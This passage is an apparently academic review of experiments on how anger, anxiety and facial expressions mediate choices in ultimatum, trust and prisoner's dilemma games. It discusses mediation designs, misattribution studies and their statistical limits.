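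Imai and colleagues warn that a nudge meant to anger people may calm some of them, because writing about an emotion may relieve it. This is a serious worry for the ultimatum game, since Xiao and Houser found that responders who could send a note rejected fewer low offers. The results also apply only to people whose anger the nudge can change. In a simulation by Imai and colleagues, such people made up 73% of one group and 39% of the other.

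The same simulation shows how much the extra manipulation adds. It is based on an experiment in which a news story raised both anxiety and opposition to immigration, and it uses a population in which the story's true indirect effect through anxiety is 0.30. Here is what each design could establish without assuming that anxiety has the same effect after either story.

| Design | Lowest possible indirect effect | Highest possible indirect effect |
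|---|---|---|
| Randomise the story only | −0.18 | 0.83 |
| Parallel | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| Parallel encouragement | 0.03 | 0.72 |

Both of the new designs show that the effect is positive, but neither says much about its size.

Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, list the design of better experiments of this kind as an open problem and suggest randomising people twice. In an ultimatum game, the researcher would randomise the offer, measure the responder's anger, and then randomly assign the responder to something calming or a neutral wait. This would show how the effect of calming people depends on how angry they already were. The design would still rely on the cross-world assumption, which they say randomisation cannot enforce.

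### Blocking a route

Researchers sometimes hold the mediator fixed and measure how much of the treatment's effect disappears. The strategy method does roughly this by having subjects decide before they receive any offer that could make them angry. But the amount that disappears needn't equal the indirect effect.

Suppose nobody rejects fair offers, calm responders reject 30% of low offers, and angry ones reject 80%. A low offer leaves half of responders angry, while a fair offer leaves 10% angry because they arrived in a bad mood. Suppose also that anger has the same effect on the people who get angry as it would on the rest. Responders then reject 55% of low offers. If the experimenter keeps everybody calm, they reject 30%, so blocking anger lowers the rejection rate by 25 percentage points. If only 10% were angry, as after a fair offer, they would reject 35% of low offers, so the indirect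 effect is 20 points. The other 5 points come from people who would have been angry even after a fair offer, and whose anger matters only when the offer is low.

*Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in experiments where people choose between invented profiles, such as candidates for mayor. A voter who learns a candidate's race may infer the candidate's party and vote on that basis. Stating the party blocks the inference, but the researcher then doesn't know what voters would have inferred. Aklin and colleagues add a second experiment in which different people see the profiles and guess the party without choosing a candidate. Under the usual mediation assumptions, researchers can combine these guesses with an experiment that randomises both race and party to estimate the indirect effect of race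 through party.

In the study, a candidate's race affected votes strongly through party. Political experience had a small indirect effect through party and a large direct effect. The amount by which a treatment's effect shrank when the profile stated the candidate's party was sometimes a poor measure of the treatment's indirect effect.

Asking separate people for their guesses avoids the risk that answering a question about the mediator changes a player's choice. The design suits beliefs better than feelings, though, because an experimenter can change what a player believes by telling her what her partner wants, but can't make her angry just by telling her she is angry.

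### Anxiety and trust

Tasks meant to produce one emotion usually produce several. Someone who writes about a frightening event may also become angry or sad, so a change in her behaviour may have nothing to do with fear. In *The Influence of Emotion on Trust* (2016), the political scientists Daniel Myers and Dustin Tingley addressed this problem by inducing negative emotions before a trust game, measuring which emotions people felt, and using mediation analysis to work out which of them affected trust.

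Myers and Tingley found that only anxiety lowered trust. Anger and guilt had no apparent effect, though both are unpleasant. Appraisal theorists distinguish emotions partly by how certain people feel about what is happening. Anxiety involves little certainty, while anger and guilt involve a lot. Myers and Tingley conclude that negative emotions reduce trust only if they make people less certain about their situation.

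This is good reason to doubt that bad moods in general make people less trusting. It less clearly favours an emotion-based account over rational choice, because an anxious player may think repayment less likely and make the best choice given that belief.

The analysis also relies on measured emotions. A person with an anxious temperament may report more anxiety after any task and also trust strangers less, for reasons that have little to do with her feelings during the experiment. Because Myers and Tingley randomised the tasks, such differences in temperament can't explain the tasks' total effects, but they could still explain the part credited to anxiety.

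### Anger with something else to blame

After their pilot, Srivastava and colleagues gave the responder a false explanation for her anger without trying to change the anger itself. If she thinks something other than the offer made her angry, she should be less inclined to take it out on the proposer, even though she finds the offer just as unfair.

In one experiment, 82 students imagined a teaching assistant who gave their best paper a C and then showed it to the class as an example of bad work. They also described something similar that had happened to them. Some then read that this task made many people angry for 15 to 20 minutes, and that they should try not to let the feelings influence them. Finally, everyone got an ultimatum offer of $1 or $5 out of $10.

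The instruction not to be influenced was a weakness, since people may simply have taken it as telling them to calm down. In another experiment, 128 students first described a few mundane events. Some were warned only that earlier participants had found the task boring and strange and had been angry about it. Others read that it had made people sad.

| Explanation given | Rejected $1, infuriating task | Rejected $1, mundane task |
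|---|---|---|
| None | 14 of 15 (93%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| The task causes anger | 16 of 27 (59%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| The task causes sadness | not tested | 21 of 27 (78%) |

Blaming the task for anger reduced rejections of $1 offers by 34 percentage points in one experiment and 30 in the other, while blaming it for sadness made no significant difference. Almost nobody rejected offers of $5 in any condition. Ratings of unfairness and anger at the offer did not differ significantly between the groups.

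An account based only on payoffs and the proposer's intentions cannot easily explain this drop in rejections, because the warning changed neither. The warning also gave the responder no information about the proposer, so a calm preference for returning unkindness should have led her to reject as often as before. The sadness condition makes it unlikely that just any warning makes people more accommodating.

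The samples are small. In the experiment with the mundane task, the drop in rejections from 80% to 50% was only just significant, and it wouldn't have been if one more of the 20 responders without a warning had accepted. An experimenter would need about 36 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop that large. Pooling the two experiments gives 30 rejections out of 35 without a warning about anger and 26 out of 47 with one, a difference that would be unlikely to arise by chance (*p* is about 0.003). *Power and sample size calculations for causal mediation analysis* (2026) provides formulas for planning trials around an indirect effect, which would be useful in a replication that also varied the offer and treated anger as a yes-or-no mediator.

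The warning may also have reduced anger. Average anger at the $1 offer was lower with the warning in both experiments (4.4 against 5.2 on a seven-point scale in one, and 4.2 against 4.8 in the other). Neither difference was significant, but the groups were too small to rule out a fall of more than a point and a half. If anger did fall, the warning may have worked partly by making people less angry. That would still support the emotion-based account, though through a different mechanism from the one Srivastava and colleagues describe.

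More than half of responders who had something else to blame for their anger still rejected $1. Some of them may not have believed the warning, and others may have rejected the offer because it was unfair. The pilot's direct path from unfairness to rejection suggests that at least some of these rejections had nothing to do with anger. But the share who still rejected can't be used to estimate the direct effect, because nobody knows how completely the warning stopped anger from affecting choice.

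### From a smile to an expectation

Causal-chain experiments work best when the researcher can manipulate the mediator precisely, and beliefs about another person are easier to manipulate than feelings. *Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making* (de Melo, Carnevale and colleagues, 2014) reports five experiments that tested reverse appraisal, in which people infer from a partner's face what the partner wants, and from that whether the partner will cooperate. In the five-arrow diagram, this is the arrow from a partner's expressions to a player's choices, with an inference in the middle.

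For the first link, 1,256 people online imagined playing one round of a prisoner's dilemma with a partner named Ethan. They learned the outcome, watched a video of his animated face, and answered questions about how he saw the situation. They took joy to mean that he liked the outcome, regret to mean that he disliked it and blamed himself, and anger to mean that he disliked it and blamed them.

To test the second link, 426 other participants read Ethan's view in a text message, such as "I do not like this outcome and I blame myself for it", while his face stayed neutral. They then judged how likely he was to cooperate next time. Their judgments varied across outcomes much like those based on his facial expressions. A direct comparison of the two experiments found no significant difference, although one three-way test came fairly close (*p* = 0.093).

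The chain has the same weakness as the invented population, because the people who read appraisals accurately from a face might be the ones whose expectations depend least on those appraisals. An earlier experiment in the same paper, with 926 people, is better evidence because it combined faces and messages. The figures are average expectations of cooperation on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome and emotion | Neither | Face only | Message only | Both |
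|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated, joy | 3.70 | 4.93 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Both cooperated, regret | 3.98 | 2.90 | 2.44 | 2.65 |
| Ethan exploited the participant, regret | 3.21 | 4.63 | 5.02 | 5.16 |
| Ethan exploited the participant, joy | 2.91 | 2.67 | 2.98 | 2.86 |

A joyful face after mutual cooperation raised expectations by 1.23 points when there was no message. When people already knew from a message that Ethan liked the outcome, adding the face changed expectations by −0.18. Similarly, a regretful face after exploitation raised expectations by 1.42 points alone and by 0.14 when added to the message. If a face raised expectations by some route other than showing what Ethan wanted, it should also have raised them when the message was present. Joy after exploitation made no difference in any form, presumably because the defection had already shown what he wanted.

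These results concern what people expected of an imaginary partner. They do not show whether participants would have cooperated, or whether a smile would have led them to cooperate by pleasing them, without changing their expectations. De Melo and colleagues did not measure participants' own feelings and recommend that future studies do so. They also remark that using a face as evidence of someone's intentions is, from a certain perspective, rational.

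### Changing a feeling without changing a belief

Every experiment that manipulates anger relies on the induced anger working like the anger a low offer causes. This is hard to achieve because anger from a film or a memory isn't directed at the person who made the offer. The experimenter can direct it at the proposer by telling the responder that the proposer laughed at her, but this also gives the responder information about the proposer that might lead even a calm person to reject the offer.

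Srivastava and colleagues got around this by changing what the responder believed about her own anger, but that is still a change in belief. A responder who uses her anger as evidence that someone has treated her badly may reasonably discount it when she learns that a boring task could have caused it, as she would discount a reading from a faulty thermometer. On that interpretation, feelings influence choices as information, and a rational choice theorist could accept the result by adding to the model a belief about what one's own feelings mean.

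Srivastava and colleagues define anger as a set of feelings, thoughts and bodily reactions towards the person responsible for an unexpected bad outcome. If the thought that somebody is responsible is part of anger, no experiment can remove the thought and keep the anger, so "the effect of anger with beliefs held fixed" has no clear meaning. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying a narrower variable, such as bodily arousal or how bad someone feels, but their findings wouldn't necessarily apply to anger.

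Anger and judgments of unfairness may also influence each other. The mediation analyses assume that unfairness causes anger and not the reverse, but an angry person may come to think worse of an offer the longer she looks at it. A double-blind trial of a drug that reduces arousal would come closer than a film or a writing task to changing a feeling without supplying information. But if responders who took the drug accepted more low offers and also judged those offers less unfair, we could not tell from their choices whether the drug had removed an urge to retaliate or changed their opinion of the proposer.
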